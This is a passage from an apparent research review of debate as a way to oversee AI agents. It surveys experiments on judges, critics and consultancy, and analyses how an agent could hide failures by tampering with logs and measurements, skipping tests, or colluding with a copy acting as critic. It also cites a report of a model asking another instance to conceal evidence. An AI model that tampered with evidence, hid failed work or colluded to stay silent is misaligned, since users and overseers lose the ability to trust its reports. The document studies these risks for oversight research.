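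A defender of debate can answer that tampering leaves evidence. The critic could point out that the compiler file is only a few bytes long, or ask the judge to compile a small program. An agent that fakes one record has to make it agree with every other record the critic might check. Developers can also copy the log to a machine that the agent has no permission to change, which protects it well as long as the agent cannot get into that machine.

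Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors are worth having, but they don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat them all. They also think it would be dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them. Even sending people to look inside the vault could fail. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the visitors and writes their report, probably with the help of other AI systems.

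Researchers call this kind of interference measurement tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* treats it mainly as a thought experiment, but researchers have since built tests for detection methods. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) calls for better benchmarks and detection techniques, and says researchers could do much of this work with the AI systems of the time. It also lists training a policy and measuring success more directly as future work. Training a policy matters because a detector that works on prepared examples may fail against a system whose training rewards it for getting past the detector, and a critic would face the same pressure.

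### Facts that neither debater knows

If an agent installs CUDA and never tries to run it, neither debater may know whether it works. Disclosure theory shows that even the possibility of ignorance protects a party with something to hide. Suppose half the laptop salesmen have no certificate and cannot prove that they lack one. Buyers then can't treat silence as proof of a score of 1. They estimate a silent salesman's score at about 2.6, so salesmen with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from those without certificates.

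An agent can therefore benefit from not learning whether its work has errors. If it expects a test to fail, it may do better to skip the test and honestly report that it found no errors. Under plain RLHF, the user may never notice that the test is missing.

When an agent avoids running a test, debate can still help because the critic gains by running it. Debate then produces new information as well as bringing out what the parties already know. But the critic needs enough time and access in each case, and some tests can't be run yet, such as checking how a program handles next year's data. The critic can still point out that the evidence is missing, and the judge can lower the rating, but that also penalises agents whose work is sound.

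### Blind spots that copies share

The simplest way to build a critic is to copy the agent and give the copy the opposite reward. It will be as capable as the agent, but it may miss the same errors.

Suppose a critic proves half of all hidden failures, which is too few in the CUDA example. If three critics each prove half of them independently, at least one proves a given failure 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time, which is enough even for the judge who updates on silence. If the three are copies that always miss the same failures, the rate stays at 50%, and their silence may reassure the judge far more than it should.

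Training can also make a shared blind spot more important than it first appears. A critic might catch 98% of failures hidden by one method and 50% of those hidden by another. If nine in ten of the hidden failures in a test set use the first method, the critic scores 93%. An agent that trains against this critic will learn to use the second method, and the critic's success rate will fall to 50%.

There is a good argument that this worry has limits. If the agent devised a trick by reasoning, a copy should be able to think of the same trick if it searches long enough. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the vault's camera. The vault's operator exploits number 9, while an observer of similar ability happens to think of only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. An observer who checked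 all hundred would find the problem. A critic can do that checking, and once it names number 9, the judge can follow the explanation.

But reinforcement learning can also reward a habit that the model never reasoned about. An agent may learn to write reports in a way that gets better ratings, without knowing what errors this conceals. A copy would then have no plan to reconstruct. Developers can reduce this risk by using critics from different model families, or critics with different training data and tools. Christiano and colleagues recommend similar variety for systems that report on other systems, including data from people who are likely to make different mistakes. However, a critic from another family may be less capable than the agent.

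### Debaters who stay silent together

A critic might also know about a failure and choose not to mention it. Zero-sum rewards are supposed to prevent this. Suppose the winner of each debate gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and two systems take turns as agent and critic on tasks where the agent has hidden a failure. Whether both always expose the failure or both always keep quiet, each wins half its debates and averages 0. They therefore gain nothing by agreeing to keep quiet, and either can do better by breaking the agreement.

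A small change in the rewards can undo this. Suppose the developer also gives each system 0.5 whenever the judge accepts the work, to encourage them to finish tasks. If both systems stay silent, the agent now gets 1.5 and the critic gets −0.5, so each system averages 0.5 as they swap roles. Exposure still averages 0. A critic that breaks the agreement gains 1.5 in that debate compared with staying silent, but if the other system then exposes every failure, it loses that gain over the next three debates.

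Defenders can reply that training usually treats each debate separately, so the systems have no chance to retaliate. A critic that stays silent when it could have won also loses reward, so training should make such silence less common. Both replies are sound, but they apply to systems whose behaviour follows from their training rewards. Copies of one model might coordinate without having interacted before, because each can predict what the other is likely to do. A critic might also favour the agent for reasons unrelated to reward. OpenAI has reported that a model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence, which makes this possibility hard to dismiss, although those instances were not opponents in a debate.

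Even occasional silence from a critic can matter. If a critic can prove 90% of hidden failures but stays silent about one in nine of those, it exposes only 80%. At that rate, the agent in the CUDA example earns as much by hiding errors as by logging them.

### Facts with no counterpart in human concepts

Even if the records are intact and the critic knows the relevant fact and wants to reveal it, the judge still has to understand it. This part of the problem most concerns Christiano and colleagues, who look for a way to get an AI system to report what it knows about the vault. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

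The vault's predictor can forecast the footage from a camera that a thief has tampered with only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a "reporter", a part of the system that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on cases where they can answer the questions themselves, and hope that it will also answer correctly in cases where they can't.

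Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If people label a case wrongly, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistake. When a new attack fakes the camera's video perfectly, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

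Debate could help people label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues consider it together with other methods in which AI systems help people understand more. They assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, so that the assistants honestly explain everything they can within the limits of their abilities, time and computing power. People can then recognise many attacks that would otherwise have fooled them, and use those cases to train the reporter.

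But the vault's AI might discover an attack that depends on physics people don't know. In the paper's example, it exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The AI learned this fact through gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network to improve its predictions. The assistants would have to teach the fact to people through arguments and experiments, which might take far more computing power than training the vault's AI did.

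Christiano and colleagues compare this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take far fewer resources than training a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. If explanation takes too many resources, the human simulator can learn to imitate people who have had as much help as debate can practically give. It would still miss the transistor attack, and its answers would match every label in its training data. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that debate would not solve the problem even if every other objection to it were overcome.

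The critic in a debate has a similar incentive to the human simulator, because its reward depends on what the judge believes. A critic that correctly explains the transistor attack may lose if the judge can't understand the explanation. It might do better by falsely claiming that a cable is loose. The judge would then reach the right verdict for a false reason, and training would reward the critic for making things up.

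How much this counts against debate depends on how strong a guarantee one wants. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. They also restrict themselves to simple questions about the world. The location of a diamond is a familiar fact even if the method of stealing it is not, so a critic may be able to prove the theft without explaining the physics. For example, it could ask the judge to scratch the stone, if the agent has no control over that test. In the CUDA example, a software engineer already understands the folder, the compiler and the error message.

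Christiano and colleagues advise pushing debate and related methods as far as possible. They think these methods may have a good chance of catching many dishonest reporters, especially if people also devise tricky cases. For example, a critic could search for two situations that look almost the same, where the tampering is obvious in only one, and show them to the judge. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably imitating human judgment, although they warn that a reporter could also learn to keep its false answers consistent. They consider it plausible that a combination of methods would work in practice on straightforward cases, but they expect it would almost certainly fail for sufficiently large models that have learned to pursue their own goals.

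## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source material

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters looked at an image, and one named the right digit while the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

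Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the unaided judge chose among ten digits and the judge of a debate chose between two. However, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about an image to win on it.

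The liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start. In a version without this rule, the liar could change plan as the pixels were revealed, and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Dishonest debaters gained a similar advantage in the physics debates by changing what "the iceberg" meant.

Neither debater could misstate a pixel's value, so the liar could deceive the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. The rules also barred debaters from revealing blank pixels, so an honest debater couldn't prove that a stroke was missing. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to present as an 8.

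These debaters used no language and had no training. They had full access to the judge and chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 ways the game could continue. The experiment therefore shows what near-perfect players can prove to one weak, fixed judge.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each can reveal only one pixel but may describe as many as they like. If a debater falsely claims that a pixel is green, the opponent can reveal it and win. An opponent who doesn't is in effect admitting that the claim is true. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but report no figures.

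### Stories that the judge could skim

Later researchers used text instead of pixels. They took questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and had someone argue for each.

One question asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers defending the two answers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters will be displeased. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The other replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

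In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to write such arguments, each with one to three short extracts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, with three assigned to each question. They could see the whole story but had only 90 seconds to use it. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts, and some saw the story, the extracts and the arguments.

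The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In the largest group of questions, about half the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. Almost a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals, because the two arguments in the earlier study did not respond to each other. The 16 judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who read both rounds of argument were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. Those who had only the story and the extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference wasn't statistically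 significant.

Judges who read the arguments were also more often confident and wrong. This effect disappeared when the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining was the better choice for judges who were less than 75% sure.

Neither study included consultancy. Both compared judges who saw the arguments with judges who had the story and the extracts that a careful reader had picked out. The studies therefore tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen evidence, which is a harder test than comparing debate with no help.

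### Stories that the judge could not read

Michael and colleagues gave the judge no direct access to the story. Their 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

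Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers did not test judges without help, but judges' estimates before reading any arguments were nearly always close to 50%.

How often the judge believed the wrong side is a more useful measure for concealed failures. Human consultants defending a wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, while debaters in the same position did so 16% of the time. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If a system is right more than 84% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be more accurate than these debates were, but will also approve every one of its failures.

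The difference between 84% and 74% only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, so the two conditions had different mixes of participants. They checked their results with partial controls.

"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" also tested GPT-4 in place of the human experts and found no benefit from debate. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often in consultancies where it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%). In debates, about 35% of the material it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters.

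In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing its opponent's. The debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its side, while the judge learned from the correct answers. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Both figures average over all the debaters, from weak to strong, so the improvement came from better judging, not better arguments. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions.

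*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of every argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The figure for people without help comes from a separate test with 24 questions and 480 judgements.

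| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Claude 2 | Claude 2, before training | 73.1% | Not tested | 67.2% |
| Claude 2 | Claude 2, after training | 77.7% | Not tested | 67.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

For comparison, a GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the story reached 92.5%.

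Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped their judges but not those of Parrish and colleagues. In Michael's experiment, debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't skim the story. The other experiments make the last reason the most likely. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were just as accurate when they couldn't ask questions, and that model judges did best after only one or two rounds. Radhakrishnan's judge gained from single statements with no rebuttal. Debate seems to help most when the judge has no other way to learn about the story.

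### What the quotation check contributes

Debaters in the experiments with language models put their quotations between special markers. Software then searched the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled each quotation as verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Because the words must match exactly, a debater who misquotes by accident gets the same label as one who makes a quotation up.

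Khan and colleagues tested the effect of quotations by running debates and consultancies in three versions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was lowest when the experts could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Free argument gave the side with the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead. The researchers kept the arguments because they make debates easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

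This fits the earlier finding by Parrish and colleagues that extracts helped judges but arguments did not. Human judges seem to have realized this themselves, since 81% of those who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on the quotations.

Quoting more of the source is not enough to make judges more accurate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultations, even though the human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and the two debaters together revealed only 3.5%. The second debater contributed different passages, chosen by someone with a reason to look for what the first had left out.

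The check confirms that certain words appear in the story, but not what they mean. In the alien ship example, both sides could have had the same line verified. An agent could similarly quote a genuine log line about a completed installation as proof that CUDA works, when the line actually refers to the graphics driver.

Quotations are also a poor way to prove that something is absent. The honest writer's best point was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no extract can show but a search for the phrase would settle. Khan and colleagues found that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

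Model judges sometimes treated unverified quotations as true despite instructions to ignore them, so a developer who uses a model as judge might do better to remove such quotations from the transcript.

### How consultants hid the decisive passage

Both teams that used human judges reviewed the transcripts to find out why judges chose wrong answers. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 of their cases. The table gives the share of wrongly judged sessions in which each problem occurred, and a session can have several problems.

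| Problem | Consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo | Consultancy, people | Debate, GPT-4-Turbo | Debate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | 52% | – | – |
| Honest side chose its evidence poorly | 13% | 20% | 67% | 46% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or piece of evidence | 11% | 20% | 25% | 38% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent properly | – | 0% | 26% | 21% |

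A dishonest consultant would quote real lines from the story that seemed to support the wrong answer and leave out those that refuted it. Judges often suspected this and asked for evidence on the other side, but usually didn't get it. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can treat a salesman's silence as bad news because an honest salesman would have something to show. Here, an honest consultant might also have no contrary passage to offer because the story contains none, so the judge couldn't tell whether a consultant was hiding evidence or had none to give.

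Careful questioning sometimes brought out the missing passage. Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder with longer sources and more skilful consultants, because the judge has to guess what to ask about.

With a second debater, the judge no longer has to guess. The story often contained a line that clearly supported the right answer or refuted the opponent, and the honest debater only had to quote it. Most of the remaining errors arose because the honest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, chose a weaker quotation or repeated one from an earlier round.

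Both teams find this encouraging because better debaters should make fewer such mistakes, but dishonest debaters would improve too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily when defending a wrong answer. Some of the 84% may therefore be due to poor lying, which is much harder to detect in a transcript than a missed quotation.

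Some of the judges' mistakes look easy to prevent. In debates between people, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after the judge stopped the debate at one round, before either side could reply to the other. Requiring a second round would prevent this. Khan and colleagues also combined several people's verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

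### How far to trust a confident judge

If a judge's confidence is reliable, a developer can discard low-confidence verdicts and train only on the rest. Researchers call such a judge well calibrated. For example, a well-calibrated judge who claims to be 80% sure is right about 80% of the time.

Michael and colleagues found that judges' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. Calibration was weakest at high confidence, where judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate were right only 88% of the time.

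The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were also better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, and tended to be underconfident. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge in both debate and consultancy. Sometimes it reversed its verdict because the researchers had swapped the order of the two answers, yet it was more than 98% confident both times. Discarding its low-confidence verdicts would therefore leave many of these errors. The researchers reduced the problem by having it judge every debate twice, once with the answers in each order.

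### Whether more persuasive debaters help the truth

Training a debater to win makes it more persuasive, which could help the wrong side as much as the right one. To investigate this, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of help in choosing or revising their arguments. They rated each debater by how often it won, as in chess.

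Nearly all the debaters did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When a model debated a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because there was no opponent to expose their more convincing lies.

Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with people. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled human experts raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate but lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Radhakrishnan, however, found no clear relationship between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy, although accuracy fell sharply when the dishonest debater was stronger than the honest one. Most of these experiments used equally strong opponents, so results could be much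 worse when a critic is less capable than the agent it reviews.

This result also calls for caution because developers had already trained the models to be honest, and the models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues chose questions with plausible wrong answers to limit this, but some of the advantage of telling the truth may still come from the models' reluctance to lie. The researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

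The models date from 2023, several generations ago, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is also weaker optimisation than training a debater on thousands of verdicts.

### How closely a story resembles an agent's log

Nobody in these experiments could alter the story. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a plot that supports the wrong answer. An agent that writes its own log can falsify the evidence before the debate begins. The digit experiment would have had the same problem if one of the debaters had drawn the digit.

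Both debaters could also read the whole story, so the honest one always had access to the decisive passage. A critic reviewing an agent may have only part of the record. Even with the full record, it may have to search far more text than the roughly 7,000 tokens of a typical story, and honest debaters often chose poor evidence even at that length. A closer test would delete the decisive passage from the honest debater's copy and measure how much the judge's accuracy falls. The honest debater could still challenge the other side's reasoning, but the judge would be in much the same position as in a consultancy, where the only person with the passage has a reason to hide it.

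Finally, the researchers kept only questions that all the readers with unlimited time had answered the same way. Even so, Michael and colleagues attribute 13% of the debates that judges got wrong to faulty questions. Whether CUDA works is just as clear-cut, but it is harder to establish if an agent switched off error messages to hide a failure or to keep its log short. That question is more like those about a story's mood, on which Parrish and colleagues found the two sides' arguments more evenly matched.

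The judges in Michael and colleagues' study knew that exactly one of the two answers was right, and they began with no opinion about which. A user reviewing an agent's work doesn't know whether there is a failure to find. The user will also be inclined to approve the work after reading a confident report and a clean log. The study did not test whether debate can change the mind of a judge who starts with a strong opinion.

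## Experiments in which the judge sees everything but is less able

A judge who has not read a story learns something from every genuine quotation from it that the debaters provide. When the judge has the same question, program or puzzle as the debaters, their arguments may add nothing, or may persuade the judge to abandon a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations in 2024 and found that most of debate's advantage disappeared when the debaters saw nothing that the judge could not.

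### Debate against a judge who answers alone

The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine tests. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four language models of varying strength judged. In three of the tests, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others had no article and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. In the ninth, the debaters and the judge saw the same image.

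Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline. A harder test is whether judges do better after a debate than when they answer the question alone. With a hidden article, three of the four judges did. On the five tests without an article, only GPT-3.5 improved significantly (p = 0.037). Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 is as able as the debaters. If they are right, debate brings a small benefit or none on these five tests.

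They suggest that the judges may lack practice. Developers train models to answer questions directly, and a model rarely has to decide between two opposing speeches. Training the judges might therefore help, as it did for Radhakrishnan's judge in the story experiments.

A second comparison by Kenton and colleagues was more favourable to debate. The AI system defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right 84% of the time on the tests without an article. In this open form of consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the system's answer when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued against the system, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones, a trade-off that someone worried about concealed failures might accept.

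However, three rounds of debate were no better than one, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made no substantial difference. Kenton and colleagues call both results mildly negative signs for training, because picking the best draft roughly approximates training a debater to win.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues removed the requirement to defend an assigned answer. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and another copy of that model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, open consultancy, the judge saw the same solution and defence but had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer an abstract rule and produce a grid that follows it.

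The judges are scored on macro-F1, which depends on recognising both right and wrong solutions. If 80 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100, it is 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it catches none of the failures. The table shows how this score changes when the critic joins, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of summarising what the speakers told them.

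| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

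The first three gains are statistically significant (p < 0.01) and the last two changes are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain halved to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. In all three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions (a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points) and rejected about as many right ones as before.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic told it. In the other two, the critic had almost no such advantage, and the judges checked less once they had a critic. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough for success. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but can't establish a rule, especially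 since each pairing had either both features of the successful ones or neither.

The critic's first statement produced almost the whole benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were also within three points of the critic's. The weak judges seem to have gained more from a good second opinion than from the rebuttals. Nobody had trained the critics to win, so the experiment provides little evidence about how these judges would cope with a critic that benefits from making false objections.

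A critic's advantage over the judge is useful only while the judge can still check what the critic points out, so a larger gap in ability is not always better. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a simulated war game. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but success fell in every game as the gap widened.

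### People who begin with a wrong belief

The judges in those experiments were all language models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in five experiments in which Claude Opus 4.5 did the arguing. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who believes that these aircraft never existed will probably believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief of this kind. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read one debate or consultancy, and chose again.

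| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

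Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but the evidence that it beat consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point difference in final accuracy between groups that small could easily be chance. The final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When Carro and colleagues asked a separate group about a related statement that the debate had not covered, accuracy was 58.4% (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%).

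Judges' confidence was somewhat useful for predicting whether they were right. In the combined data from people who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% when the judge claimed at least 75% confidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. No document was hidden from the human judges, but they didn't know the facts, and the debaters did. The model judges' training data probably included those facts. These judges started at around 85% or higher in most cases, so they had little to gain from a debate and could still be misled by it. The researchers also instructed some models to hold mistaken beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50% to 60% across judges with true and false beliefs, while Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further toward whichever side it already favored. The researchers had also told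 these judges to stay in character, so a judge that didn't change sides may have been following that instruction rather than acting on a belief.

Rahman and colleagues (2025) had already studied contested claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also with human and model judges whose starting beliefs were either mainstream or sceptical. Carro and colleagues report that debate did better than consultancy in that study, although people gained less from debate than in Carro's later study, having started from a higher level. Model judges playing a person with particular beliefs were more accurate than both human judges and models without such a role. They weren't in Carro's experiment, so the way a model is given its beliefs may matter a great deal.

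### Letting the experts change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether two experts should try to settle their disagreement before a weak judge decides between them. They asked pairs of strong models difficult exam questions and kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, the two looked for the precise point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

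| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts advise the judge separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accept the more accurate expert's first answer | 64.6% |

Random guessing between the experts' two answers would score 50% on average, so debate gave these judges essentially no help in choosing. Resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and experts, and in eight of those the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The advantage disappeared when the stronger GPT-4 was the judge.

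This is a real difficulty for debate between honest experts, but resolution removes most of the oversight. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the experts had agreed on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts reason in good faith, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on a wrong answer. A procedure that rewards the critic for adopting the other side's view would help an agent hide a failed installation.

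### Errors that all point the same way

A judge's random mistakes average out, but a debater can learn to exploit mistakes that follow a pattern. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for such patterns in 369 people, who each judged one debate about which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. The judges hadn't read the story, so this was a hidden-information setting, but the researchers held the facts almost constant and changed how one side argued. That side argued at greater length, used professional jargon or logical fallacies, or made its opening claim an anchor for everything that followed.

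These styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimated effect of each style was between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. However, training would also select arguments for their effect on a judge.

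Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four mystery stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so those two may have been easier. It is somewhat encouraging that judges who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is a correlation, but it fits with human judges' reliance on quotations in the story experiments.

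In the 2025 UK AISI essay *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving considers how a debate protocol could handle such errors. Suppose people answer at most a small share *ε* of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Irving would let Bob replace the human answers to a share *ε* of all questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice then wins only with an argument that would survive that many human errors. An argument that rests on one person's answer to one question fails, because Bob can replace that answer.

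The share of questions that people get wrong, *ε*, depends on which questions are counted. Imagine 10,000 ordinary questions about software logs, of which people get 100 wrong, so *ε* is 1%. Trained debaters do not pick questions at random, and if the dishonest one steers every dispute towards those 100, the judge will be wrong every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same problem in AI-written research, where optimisation would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

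Developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly. A reader of the essay asked how anyone could check that assumption when the right answers are unknown. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could recheck some of the answers, or developers could raise *ε* until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets the safety margin by what still allows useful progress.

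### Whether a jury would do better

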